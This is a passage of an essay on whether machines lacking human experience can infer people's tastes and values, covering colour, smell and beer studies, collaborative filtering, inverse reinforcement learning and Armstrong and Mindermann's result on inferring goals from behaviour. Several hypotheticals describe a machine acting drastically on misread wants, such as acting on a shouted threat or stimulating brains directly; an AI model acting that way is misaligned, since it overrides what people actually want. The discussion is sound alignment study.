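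Palmer and Schloss (2009), in *An Ecological Valence Theory of Human Color Preferences*, tested an early version of the theory. They asked 48 people how much they liked each of 32 colours. Another 74 people had 20 seconds per colour to list things of that colour. The researchers dropped abstract ideas such as peace and things that could be any colour, such as T-shirts, then sorted the rest into 280 categories. Then 98 more people rated how appealing each category was.

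The later version of the formula is

W(c) = (1/n) × Σ w(c,o) × v(o),

where the sum runs over the n things that people associate with colour c. For each thing o, v(o) is how much people like it on average, and w(c,o) is how well its colour matches c, on a scale from 0 to 1. Palmer and Schloss call W the weighted affective valence estimate, or WAVE. Their early version used how often people named a thing in place of how well it matched.

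*A test of the ecological valence theory of color preference* (Al-Rasheed, Franklin and Maule, 2022) collected the same kinds of ratings from 409 Saudi students. The students associated a strong blue with seven physical things and rated how much they liked each one on a scale from −200 to 200.

| Thing | Match | Liking | Match × liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.82 | 120 | 99 |
| Sky | 0.80 | 153 | 122 |
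| Water | 0.73 | 165 | 120 |
| Swimming pool | 0.81 | 92 | 75 |
| Crescent | 0.53 | 81 | 43 |
| River | 0.70 | 118 | 83 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 157 | 111 |

The last column adds up to 653, and dividing by seven gives blue a WAVE of about 93. The same calculation for brown, which the students associated with ten things, gives about 20. Chocolate and incense raise the average, but faeces, with a liking of −157, lowers it a lot. When other students rated the colours directly on the same scale, blue averaged 57 and brown −54. The formula put the two colours in the right order but did not predict how much the students would dislike brown.

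Anya Hurlbert and Yazhu Ling had proposed a different explanation in 2007, based on how the eye responds to light. The retina has three kinds of cone cell, which are most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths, and the visual system compares their signals. The difference L − M runs roughly from red to blue-green, and S − (L + M) runs roughly from violet to yellow-green. Hurlbert and Ling modelled liking as a weighted sum of the two:

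liking = a × (L − M) + b × (S − (L + M)).

The researchers chose the weights a and b to fit people's preferences. According to Scientific American, 208 volunteers had chosen between coloured rectangles shown in pairs. The model accounted for 70% of the variance in their preferences, or most of the differences in how much they liked each colour. A model that gave every colour the same score would account for none of it.

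The cone model did much worse on Palmer and Schloss's colours. Al-Rasheed and colleagues report that it accounted for 37% of the variance in Americans' average preferences, compared with 80% for the WAVE. In their early paper, Palmer and Schloss gave 67% for the WAVE and two different figures for the cone model, 19% and 36%.

Palmer and Schloss attribute most of the cone model's earlier success to the choice of colours. Hurlbert and Ling had used four pinks and four greens, but no strong reds or yellows. When all the colours are equally light, the two cone differences can specify any hue, so almost any preference that changes gradually from one hue to the next will fit them to some extent. The model also implies that nobody can like both violet and yellow-green more than the colours in between, yet one group of the Berkeley participants tended to.

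The two models need different amounts of human data. For the cone model, an instrument can measure the light from a paint chip and a program can calculate the cone signals from that, so only the two weights have to come from human preferences. For the WAVE, people supply everything: the list of things, how well each thing matches the colour, and how much they like each thing. A machine without human experience needs these ratings as extra information, and the model that uses more of them makes much better predictions.

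This information doesn't include anyone's opinion of the colour itself. A machine could predict that people will dislike a certain brown even if nobody has rated that colour, provided someone has told it that people dislike faeces. Text is full of such facts. The Berkeley participants who rated the things saw only written descriptions, so a person blind from birth could have done this part of the work, and a language model could probably guess most of the answers. Judging how well a thing matches a colour is harder without sight, but a camera could help.

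Palmer and Schloss's evidence is a correlation, so people might instead like some things because of their colours. Palmer and Schloss reply that chocolate and faeces, which are similar in colour, would then be about equally popular. A clearer problem is that their formula underestimates how much people like dark red, because many people associate it with blood. The Saudi students also associated dark red with blood and disliked blood, but dark red was their second favourite of the 24 colours, after dark blue.

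The formula also works less well outside the United States. Al-Rasheed and colleagues found that associations with objects accounted for 50% of the variance among Saudi students, and they cite figures of 61% for Britain and 37% for Japan. Among the Himba, a non-industrialised people in northern Namibia, the figure was 23% and the relationship was reversed, with people preferring colours they associated with things they disliked. In an unpublished study of Chinese participants, abstract associations, such as white with peace, accounted for 54% and objects for 25%. A machine that had learned the American pattern might make confident but wrong predictions about the Himba, and so might an American.

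Even within one country, groups with similar associations can prefer different colours. Saudi men's and women's WAVEs were highly correlated (0.86), but their actual colour preferences were not significantly correlated (0.38). Women rated strong purple highest of the 24 colours, at 81 on average, while men rated it −35.

 

All these figures describe group averages, and the theory predicts one person's preferences much less accurately. Preferences also depend on what the colour is for. *Most and Least Preferred Colours Differ According to Object Context* describes earlier studies in which most people named blue as their favourite colour but wanted white or very light walls. A machine that painted the woman's bedroom blue because it is the most popular colour would probably disappoint her.

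### Smells

Chemists can predict fairly well from a molecule's structure whether people will like its smell, though they cannot easily tell what it will smell like. According to *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026), Khan and colleagues used molecules' physical and chemical properties in 2007 to predict how pleasant they smell. A public competition, the DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge, later tested how well models could predict the strength, pleasantness and character of smells. More recent systems learn which features of a molecule matter. *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks* (2026) notes that models trained on one standard dataset did better than the average human panelist on 53% of the molecules tested.

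A molecule's structure isn't always enough to predict its smell. *GraphNOSE* (2026) points out that some molecules take on a different smell as they become more concentrated. A machine choosing a scented candle for the woman would also need to know how much of each substance it contained.

Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, measured how much people agree on which smells are pleasant. They tested 225 people from nine cultures, including hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Thailand and Malaysia, farmers in the highlands of Ecuador and city dwellers in Mexico. Each person sniffed ten pens containing different molecules and ranked them from most to least pleasant.

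Differences between molecules accounted for 41% of the variance in the rankings, differences between individuals for 54%, and differences between cultures for 6% (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Two people from the same culture agreed only slightly more than two people from different cultures. Rank correlations averaged 0.32 within cultures and 0.28 between them, so two people put about 66% of the pairs of smells in the same order if they shared a culture and about 64% if they didn't.

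To check that their method could detect a strong effect of culture, Arshamian and colleagues swapped the smell labels differently for each culture. Culture then accounted for 41% of the variance, so the 6% in the real data is unlikely to be low just because the method was insensitive.

The 54% includes noise as well as personal taste. Someone who ranked the same pens again might order them slightly differently, and no interpreter could predict the change. The researchers chose the ten molecules to range from unpleasant to pleasant, which probably increased agreement. People would presumably agree less about ten expensive perfumes.

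Arshamian and colleagues then took a model from the DREAM competition and trained it on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules. In every culture, its predictions for the ten test smells matched people's rankings better than the rankings of a randomly chosen person from the same culture did, even though the model had no sense of smell and no data from any of the nine cultures.

A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose each person's liking for a smell is the sum of a shared part, which makes up 41% of the variance, and a personal part unrelated to anyone else's. Two people's likings will then correlate at 0.41. The neighbour's own liking therefore accounts for only 0.41², or about 17%, of the variance in the woman's, because it mixes the shared part with tastes that only the neighbour has. Averaging many people's ratings cancels out their personal parts and leaves the shared part,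 which accounts for the full 41%.

If she knew how unusual her tastes were, she could do better by adjusting for that. And the model could not have made its predictions unless many New Yorkers had smelled things and rated them.

An electronic nose, a set of sensors that respond to vapours, can be used instead of a chemical formula to predict how pleasant people will find a smell. In *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, its predictions for new smells were about as accurate as those of a new human smeller. This held for both Israelis and Ethiopians.

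Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, found that cultures can rank smells similarly but differ in how much they like them. They asked 394 Hadza from Tanzania, Dani from Papua, Pakistanis and Scots, aged 3 to 81, to rate 11 smells. The cultures' average rankings correlated at 0.79, and fish came last in all four. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the Hadza gave fish an average of 48.5 and the Pakistanis gave it 14. A machine given only the order could predict that both groups prefer jasmine to fish, but not that the smell of fish would bother the Pakistanis much more.

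The Hadza used a simpler rating scale than the others, which may have affected the comparison. People also tended to like smells they said they knew, and familiarity accounted for 13.5% of the variance. Knowing what the woman grew up eating might therefore help a machine.

### Beer

The flavour of food and drink is harder to predict than that of single molecules, because hundreds of substances affect one another's flavour. For *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024) measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers. They had a trained panel of 16 people taste all the beers and collected 180,000 reviews from the website RateBeer. They trained ten kinds of model on some of the beers and tested them on the rest.

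The best kind of model predicted the online reviewers' overall appreciation with an R² of 0.67, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average every time. For the trained panel's appreciation, the same kind of model had an R² of only 0.09. One likely reason is that thousands of reviews average out individual differences and mistakes, while 16 tasters leave much more noise.

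The reviewers also knew what they were drinking. More expensive beers tended to get better reviews (a correlation of 0.49), but price was much less correlated with the panel's blind ratings (0.19). Strong speciality beers differ chemically from cheap lagers, so the model may have partly learned which beers have a good reputation.

To test this, Schreurs and colleagues took an ordinary blond beer and added a mixture of substances that the model had identified as important. Their trained tasters preferred the result. The same approach improved a non-alcoholic beer. These tests were small, with 20 or 13 tasters, and can't show which of the added substances made the difference. But the tasters were responding to the flavour, which suggests that the model had learned something about flavour as well as reputation.

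Ethyl acetate gives beer a fruity flavour, and the model wrongly predicted that once there was enough of it, adding more would make no difference. Too much makes beer smell of nail polish, which anyone who can smell would notice. The model could not have learned this from the beers it was given, because people at breweries use their own sense of taste to keep most such beer from being sold.

This supports the argument against the machine, because a reliable machine must also be right in cases unlike those it has already seen. A brewer would discover the mistake in one sip. But the researchers could easily have supplied the missing information by spoiling a few dozen beers and asking people to rate them, or by telling the model that too much ethyl acetate is unpleasant.

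### Predicting taste from ratings alone

Collaborative filtering is the plainest case of predicting taste without having any. Online shops and streaming services use it to recommend things. In its simplest form, it uses no chemistry, descriptions or pictures, only a record of who gave what rating to which item. A common version predicts the rating that person u will give item i as

r(u,i) = μ + b(u) + b(i) + p(u) · q(i).

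Here μ is the average of all ratings. The person's offset b(u) is how far above or below average that person's ratings tend to be, and b(i) is the same offset for the item's ratings. The last term allows for differences in taste. Each person has a short list of numbers p(u), and each item has a list q(i) of the same length. To compute the term, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results.

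Suppose three people have rated three dishes out of 10.

| | Hot curry | Mild curry | Plain rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Omar | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Tom | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The overall average is 6. Priya's average is 7, so her offset is +1, while Omar's is 0 and Tom's is −1. The offsets for the dishes are 0 for hot curry, +1 for mild curry and −1 for rice. Using only the overall average and these offsets, the program would predict that Omar gives hot curry a 6, but he gave it a 4. The formula corrects this by using one more number for each person, p, and one more for each dish, q. It reproduces every rating in the table if p is 1 for Priya, −1 for Omar and 0 for Tom, and q is 2 for hot curry, −2 for mild curry and 0 for rice. For Omar and hot curry, it gives 6 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 2) = 4.

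Anyone who has eaten curry will recognise q as something like the amount of chilli in a dish, and p as how much a person likes chilli. The program has no information about chilli. It finds numbers that make its errors small, and these dishes happen to differ in how much chilli they contain.

If the woman gives rice a 5 and mild curry a 6, the program can work out both b and p from these two ratings. Her rating for rice equals 6 + b − 1, so her offset b is 0. Her rating for mild curry equals 6 + 0 + 1 − 2p, so p is 0.5, which means she likes chilli more than most people do. The program predicts that she will give hot curry 6 + 0 + 0 + (0.5 × 2) = 7.

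Two ratings are weak evidence, since she might have had a badly cooked mild curry. Real systems use many more people, items and numbers, and they usually penalise large values, which keeps predictions close to the average until there are enough ratings to justify moving away from it.

If the woman had rated nothing, the program would have no basis for estimating her offset or her p. It would set both to 0 and predict 6 for hot curry, as it would for any newcomer. This is a poor guess for someone who loves chilli. But a neighbour who had never met her would also have to guess, and the calculation for smells suggests that an average can predict a stranger's preferences better than one person's own taste can.

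A dish that nobody has rated causes a more serious problem. The program would predict 7 for Priya, her usual average, whether the dish was a new lentil soup or anchovies with strawberry jam. The neighbour's experience gives her an advantage here, because she can taste the dish or imagine tasting it. Designers can reduce that advantage by giving the program the ingredients or the chemistry, as in the beer study, so that it can estimate the numbers for a new dish from similar ones. The program still has trouble with a combination unlike anything in its records, and someone may have to taste it.

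Tastes also change. *Seasonal Variations in Color Preference* (2016) reports that the same people in the northeastern United States liked dark red, brown and olive more in autumn than in other seasons. Palmer and Schloss's formula could explain this only after the researchers added a term for how active each association was. A recommendation system can follow gradual changes by giving more weight to recent ratings, and it can learn a seasonal pattern from several years of data. But if the woman's stomach is upset tonight, her past ratings won't show it. The program will keep predicting a 7 for hot curry until someone tells it about her stomach, and the neighbour would need to be told too.

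### Shared and personal taste

The terms in the formula correspond roughly to the sources of variation that Arshamian and colleagues measured. The item's offset is the shared part of liking, which accounted for 41% of the variation in how people ranked their ten smells. Individuals accounted for 54%, which includes both the predictable part of personal taste (the product of p and q) and the noise. People's offsets play no role in the study because everyone used the same ten ranks.

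How much people's preferences agree depends on what they are judging. In *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, two people's pleasantness ratings for 66 odours typically correlated at 0.68, which suggests considerably more agreement than there was among Arshamian and colleagues' participants. For the attractiveness of faces, Arshamian and colleagues cite estimates that culture may account for up to 50% of the variance and individual preferences for around 40%. A machine can use data from New York to predict which smells people in a Malaysian rainforest will like, but it would be unwise to do the same for faces, or for colours among the Himba.

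When people like the same things, a machine can learn to predict what they like without having the experiences itself. It needs ratings from people who have smelled, tasted or seen those things or similar ones, but these people need not include the person whose response it is predicting. This supports the weak conclusion, because every model here depended on human ratings that a person could partly replace with her own responses. It gives little support to the strong conclusion, because the models' worst failures involved cases missing from their data, and people could supply most of those by tasting something and reporting what they thought.

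A machine has to learn a person's individual tastes from that person. Knowing her culture helps a little with predicting which smells she likes and more with colours, and a few of her own ratings can help a great deal. But neither the chemistry of coriander nor a neighbour's own experience of eating it shows whether she likes it, so the neighbour and the machine would both do best to ask her.

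## Inferring values from what people do

It is easier to ask the woman whether she likes coriander than to ask what she values, how much of one thing she would give up for another, or what she would want in situations she has never been in. She may not know, and what she tells people may differ from what she does. AI researchers have therefore tried to build machines that infer people's goals from their choices. But choices are ambiguous in a way that observing more of them cannot resolve, and this ambiguity is the strongest support for premise 4.

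### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually goes from a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from behaviour to a reward function. It has three steps:

1. Record what a person chooses in various situations.
2. Assume something about how people's choices follow from their goals.
3. Find the goals that would make the recorded choices most likely.

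Suppose the woman has a red mug and a blue mug, and takes the red one on eight mornings out of ten. If people always took what they valued most, a steady liking for red could not explain the other two mornings, so researchers usually assume that people choose well most of the time and sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version of this assumption, in which the probability that someone chooses option c is proportional to

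exp(β × U(c)).

Here U(c) is how much the person values the option, and β is how consistently they pick the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. For the two mugs, this means

P(red) / P(blue) = exp(β × [U(red) − U(blue)]).

She took the red mug four times as often as the blue one, so β × [U(red) − U(blue)] is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A machine that assumes β = 1 will conclude that the red mug is worth 1.39 units more to her than the blue one.

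Developers use much the same formula to train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better answer from each pair, and a program searches for scores that would make those choices likely.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many follow a pattern. If the woman scrolls on her phone until one o'clock every night and regrets it every morning, the machine will infer that she values scrolling more than sleep. Designers can program it to allow for known weaknesses, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that there may be important ones nobody has discovered yet.

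### One choice with three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn about people's goals without assuming anything about how well they choose. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns her wants into actions and contains all her good sense, biases and bad habits. If π stands for what she does in every situation, then

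p(R) = π.

The machine observes π and has to work out both p and R. When the woman takes the red mug, at least three pairs of p and R fit her choice.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| The red mug | She takes what she wants most | Red |
| The blue mug | She takes what she wants least | Red |
| Neither more than the other | She takes red out of habit | Red |

The same problem affects everything else she does. Any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the function and outputs what she actually does. So her behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. The formula for the mugs is also ambiguous, because her choice of the red mug on eight mornings out of ten fixes only the product β × [U(red) − U(blue)]. If β is −1 instead of 1, the same choices imply that she values the blue mug more and tends to choose the worse option.

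Watching her for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and even then, any reward function fits her behavior.

Two explanations of a person's behaviour can make the same predictions and still lead a machine to act very differently when it tries to get people what they want. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the result above, compares such explanations to rival theories in physics. Someone could propose that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the angels because both theories will always give the same answers, but a machine that tries to get people what they want still has to choose between the explanations.

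A commenter on the post describes a person who drinks a lot of coffee. He may want all that coffee, or he may wish he drank less but be unable to wake up without it. In the second case, a helpful machine would help him cut down. But a machine that can treat behaviour as a mistake could also decide that people really want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, because they would want more once they had.

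A machine cannot avoid the problem by being cautious. Suppose the mug the woman wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. If the machine always hands her the red one, it may be wrong every time and lose 1 each time. If it tosses a coin, it will lose 0.5 on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

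### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Physicists reject the angels because they make the theory more complicated without improving it. They are applying Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are better. One might hope to use the same rule to reject the idea that the woman wants blue and takes red.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the shortest program that reproduces all the woman's behaviour is a million lines long, any pair of goals and planner that fits her must be about that long or longer, because running the planner on the goals gives her behaviour. The habit explanation adds only an instruction to ignore her goals to those million lines. The explanation that she is perfectly rational adds only a rule that gives her one point for doing whatever she was going to do.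 Putting a minus sign in front of both her goals and her way of choosing turns this into the explanation that she always does what she wants least. All three explanations are within a few lines of the shortest possible length.

A sensible explanation would also record which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are, which probably takes many more lines. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of what someone wants would have to separate the effect of the digits from the person's desire for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann also observe that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that even one person's judgment of what is rational can change after hearing an argument. Behaviour alone does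 not determine which of these judgments to use.

They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with examples but do not prove it. Even if the shortest program for the woman's behaviour worked through sensible goals, simplicity would not favour those goals by much, because the other explanations could contain that program and add a few lines. The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, since two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of any explanation.

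Information from inside a person's head could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are exact opposites here. Someone who could read the steps of her decision could see whether it depended on the cards or on his manner. But a scientist looking at her brain would first have to know which activity represented the cards, and that also takes interpretation.

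### Missing data and missing assumptions

The machine could be unsure about the mugs because it has not seen enough. Perhaps the red mug is closer to the kettle, or perhaps the woman would take a green mug if she had one. Someone can test the first by swapping the mugs and the second by buying a green one.

No such test exists if the machine lacks an assumption about how the woman's choices relate to her wants. If she wants the blue mug but always takes what she wants least, she will take the red one wherever the mugs stand, just as she would if she wanted red and took what she wanted. Asking her doesn't settle the matter if the machine treats her answer as more behaviour, because someone who wanted blue and always acted against her own wishes would also say she likes red.

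*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the gap in terms of information:

H(R, p) > H(π),

where H is the amount of uncertainty about something before one learns it. Goals and planner together determine behaviour, but behaviour doesn't determine goals and planner. According to the same paper, a machine that knew both a person's behaviour and how the person was irrational could deduce her preferences. This can work only where her preferences affect what she does. If the machine knew that she took the red mug purely out of habit, it would still not know which mug she liked.

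The missing assumption might be short, such as that people usually try to get what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more detailed one called resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The assumption also counts against the idea that the woman always takes the mug she wants least. Finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best, so a shortage of time or attention could not explain her choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that building this assumption into a machine may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that such ideas require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

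Either way, the result shows that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what people want, and that someone has to supply assumptions as well. It doesn't show that a machine can never make the inference, because people can give it assumptions just as they can give it data. That stronger conclusion would need a further argument that people cannot give a machine the right assumptions.

### The alien Alice

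Armstrong has a story about how this might go wrong. An alien named Alice studies humans and notices that they speak differently in public than in private, and differently when emotional than when calm. Her own species is sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes humans are too.

She finds plenty of support for this theory. When people calmly write that strong emotions are authentic, she takes it as a rare moment of honesty in a state she considers insincere. People also praise the powerful in public, make fun of them in private, and obey them. Since the obedience matches the praise, she concludes that the praise is sincere and the jokes are a bonding ritual.

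When people take Alice aside and calmly explain her mistake, she discounts what they say because they are calm and in private. She may even agree with them, since she believes the only purpose of such conversations is polite agreement. They might then shout the correction in a crowded square, but other people there shout different things, and the correction sounds odd because it was planned calmly beforehand. Alice refines her theory by adding that calm opinions delivered emotionally in public are no more sincere than calm opinions delivered in private. This addition is true, as Armstrong points out, but it makes her overall misunderstanding worse.

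Several readers thought Alice should have done better. One was surprised by her confidence. If she had allowed from the start that sincerity might work differently in humans, she could have treated each failed conversation as a warning. Armstrong answered that this depended on whether she had the right kind of uncertainty. She can be uncertain about human sincerity only if her theory includes some alternative, and no observation of humans forces her to include the correct one. Still, a machine's designers could include several alternatives and make it check with people before doing anything drastic.

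Another reply was that a few labelled examples might be enough. A new factory worker who hears a colleague say several times a day that a machine is "flooping" eventually learns what the word means, even if she cannot define it. People could similarly show an alien ten cases of someone wanting to go for a walk, then ten of someone wanting to braid their hair, until it grasped what wanting is. Armstrong objected that goals are interpretations that people place on behaviour, not objects in the world like doorknobs. But he accepts that labels such as "this person failed to get what she wanted" can supply the information that behaviour lacks. It is still disputed how many labels a machine would need and whether it would extend them correctly to unfamiliar cases.

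Labels would not have helped Alice if she had heard them as more of the same calm private speech. A machine is in a better position than Alice, who already had her assumptions, because its designers can have it treat certain statements as correct and fit everything else around them.

A third reader blamed the fixed model of how people choose that designers give the machine. If the machine is told to use this model to find the goals that fit best, it will find some even when the model is wrong. The reader suggested using a better model, or not relying on this method alone. That seems right, but someone still has to know which model is better, and Armstrong argues that they can't learn this from behaviour.

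Armstrong suggested that Alice's predictions might be excellent, perhaps better than people's predictions about themselves. If so, she would be a good interpreter for some purposes, such as telling a shopkeeper what would sell. But she would become dangerous if she tried to give people what she thought they sincerely wanted, for example by acting on a threat that someone shouted at a football match.

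One reader also doubted Armstrong's assumption, saying that some people are more sincere when excited than when calm. So even a human interpreter who has had most of the same experiences as Alice's subjects may misjudge which of their statements to believe.

### Would human experience solve the problem?

People face the same ambiguity as Alice, yet they often agree about what others want. A neighbour who sees the woman take the red mug will assume she wants it, not that she wants the blue one and always acts against her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation.

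Simulation may be one way people apply these assumptions. If the neighbour simulates the woman choosing a mug, she may never notice her assumption that the woman's wants lead to actions in the same way as her own.

A defender of the case against the machine could reply that the neighbour has something better than an assumption, because she feels her own liking for the red mug and also sees herself take it. A machine that sees only actions never observes a want alongside the action. This gives the neighbour an advantage if people know their own wants reliably, but the evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann cite suggests that they know them only partly. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. Even if the neighbour knew her own wants perfectly, she would have only one labelled example and would still have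 to assume that the woman is like her.

Human experience therefore supplies the missing assumptions without anyone having to write them down, but it doesn't prove them. The neighbour could misread someone from a culture that shows respect in unfamiliar ways, making the same kind of mistake as Alice.

A machine could get many of the same assumptions from human writing, which is full of sentences such as "She wanted tea but picked up his coffee by mistake." Each one describes an action and labels it with a goal and an error. Writing is also behaviour, so in principle every word of it could be reinterpreted under a sufficiently perverse theory. To use writing as a source of labels, designers must decide that the machine will mostly read such sentences as people do. This requires much less than giving the machine a human life, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will apply the labels well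 in new situations.

### Learning values from similar cases

Once a machine has some labels, it must extend them to new cases. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether a machine does this better if its judgments of which actions are similar match people's.

Suppose people have rated stealing sweets at 10 out of 100 for morality and returning a lost wallet at 95. The machine has to estimate a rating for keeping extra change that a cashier hands over by mistake. A simple method is to average the known ratings, giving more weight to the more similar action. If the machine weights the theft at 0.8 and the wallet at 0.2, it predicts 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 95 = 27. If it treats keeping the change as more like returning the wallet, because both involve money, and reverses the weights, it predicts 78, the opposite verdict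 from the same ratings.

Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral the actions were and how similar they were to one another. They also collected similarity judgments from a range of language models and gave each model's judgments to a simple learning program. On each turn, the program chose one of ten actions and received the human morality rating of that action as a reward, with a little random noise. The program had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further learning.

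The more closely a language model's similarity judgments matched people's, the better the program did. It chose higher-rated actions and made fewer immoral choices, both while learning and with actions it had not seen. The researchers found much the same for most of ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness, which they based on the average ratings of 20 people.

Models with more human-like judgments may be better in other ways, which could explain some of this. But Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they scrambled the similarity information by different amounts. More scrambling led to worse choices, and past a certain point the program did worse than one that used no similarity information. A machine that badly misjudges which actions are alike might therefore do better to treat each action separately.

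The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarity judgments did not significantly help the program make predictions about unseen actions, probably because people differ in what they find hard. In a control test, the program had to learn the number of characters in each description, and human similarity judgments were not the best guide to that either. Similarity judgments seem to help with qualities that people assess in similar ways.

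This is encouraging because language models acquire fairly human-like similarity structures from text, without human experiences. But the program received people's ratings directly, so it never had to work out whether an action expressed a value or a mistake. Wynn and colleagues call human-like similarity judgments "helpful (although not sufficient)". Their raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all 50 actions came from one category of moral examples, so another group's similarity judgments might lead to different predictions.

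### Which of a person's values?

Even with the right assumptions about how people choose, designers have to decide what they want the machine to learn. The philosopher Patrick Butlin explains in *AI alignment and human reward* (2021) that people can value something by being disposed to choose it, desiring it, believing that it is good, or taking pleasure in it. A person can value something in some of these ways but not others. The woman might keep choosing to scroll on her phone while wanting to sleep, believing that sleep is better for her and no longer enjoying what she reads.

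Butlin considers whether machines should aim at people's reward functions. He means the values that people are born disposed to place on things, from which they learn their other values. Food and some kinds of social contact have positive value from the start, and injury has negative value. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. Butlin argues that a high score on a good target means that the person's life is going well for her. A life high in this kind of reward would probably include good food, friendship and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and achievement, because psychologists think people find learning rewarding in itself.

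He also gives reasons for doubt. The brain produces its own reward signals, so a machine that aimed at high reward might conclude that it should stimulate people's brains directly, which many philosophers would not call a good life. Nobody is sure how reward relates to pleasure. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory. In that case, a machine could search the woman's behaviour for a single reward function that does not exist, and sharing her feelings would not help it find one.

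### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are too incomplete a record of what people value, because a ranking leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose the woman would rather stay home tonight than go to a party. She might be tired, want to avoid someone, or have promised to phone her sister. All three reasons produce the same ranking tonight but different predictions about a party next week. This gap is easier to close than the one with the mugs, because a machine can ask her or wait to see what she does.

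A simple reward function would have particular trouble with the promise, because it scores each moment by the situation she is in and adds up the scores. Whether she ought to phone at eight depends on what she said last Monday, so designers would have to include that history in the description of tonight's situation. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the related objection that people's values form a hierarchy, and a single scale of better and worse loses the relations between them.

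Some options may not fit on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher income abroad would settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. If a machine assigned each country a number, the numbers would imply a preference, or an exact tie, that she doesn't have. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a 2026 research brief by Li on later work, cites two experiments on decisions under uncertainty in which about half the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

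Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines should model decisions in three stages. A person first judges the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security. She then weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, and finally acts. The researchers doubt that choices alone would reveal the standards. They propose that language models could help, because these models have learned from text how people use words such as "honest" and "helpful". Philosophers call the concepts behind such words thick, because they both describe and evaluate. Calling a reply to the bereaved woman "tactless" tells us more about what is wrong with it than saying that most people would prefer another reply.

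Reasons also help a machine recognise preferences that it should not simply satisfy. Li notes that people may want something because they are misinformed, or may have stopped wanting what they cannot get. She also describes an argument by Edelman and colleagues (2025) that machines that learn values without their justifications may end up serving wants that come from manipulation or addiction.

It is less clear how well language models use the concepts they have learned. Li reports that Khamassi and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could identify values such as human dignity in straightforward questions, but failed in ambiguous situations where they had to work out people's intentions and the effects of their actions. Those systems are now old, and the result doesn't show whether they failed because they lacked experience or because they reasoned poorly. Rozen and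 colleagues found that models' answers to questions about values formed a coherent, human-like pattern only when the prompt described a person for them to play. This is less worrying for an interpreter, which would need a description of the woman anyway to work out her values.

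## Reading feelings from words, faces and voices

Researchers cannot record the woman's grief the way they can record which mug she takes. Before they can say whether a machine has read her feelings correctly, they have to decide what counts as the right answer.

### What counts as the right answer

Suppose the woman phones her neighbour after her father's funeral and jokes about the sandwiches. A week later, the neighbour asks about the call, and the woman says she felt empty. Strangers who hear a recording think she sounds cheerful. Her watch recorded a fast heartbeat during the call. On a psychology test, the correct answer to a question about how a daughter feels at her father's funeral would probably be "sadness". If a machine labels the call "cheerful", its label matches the strangers' judgement but not the woman's own account or the test's likely answer.

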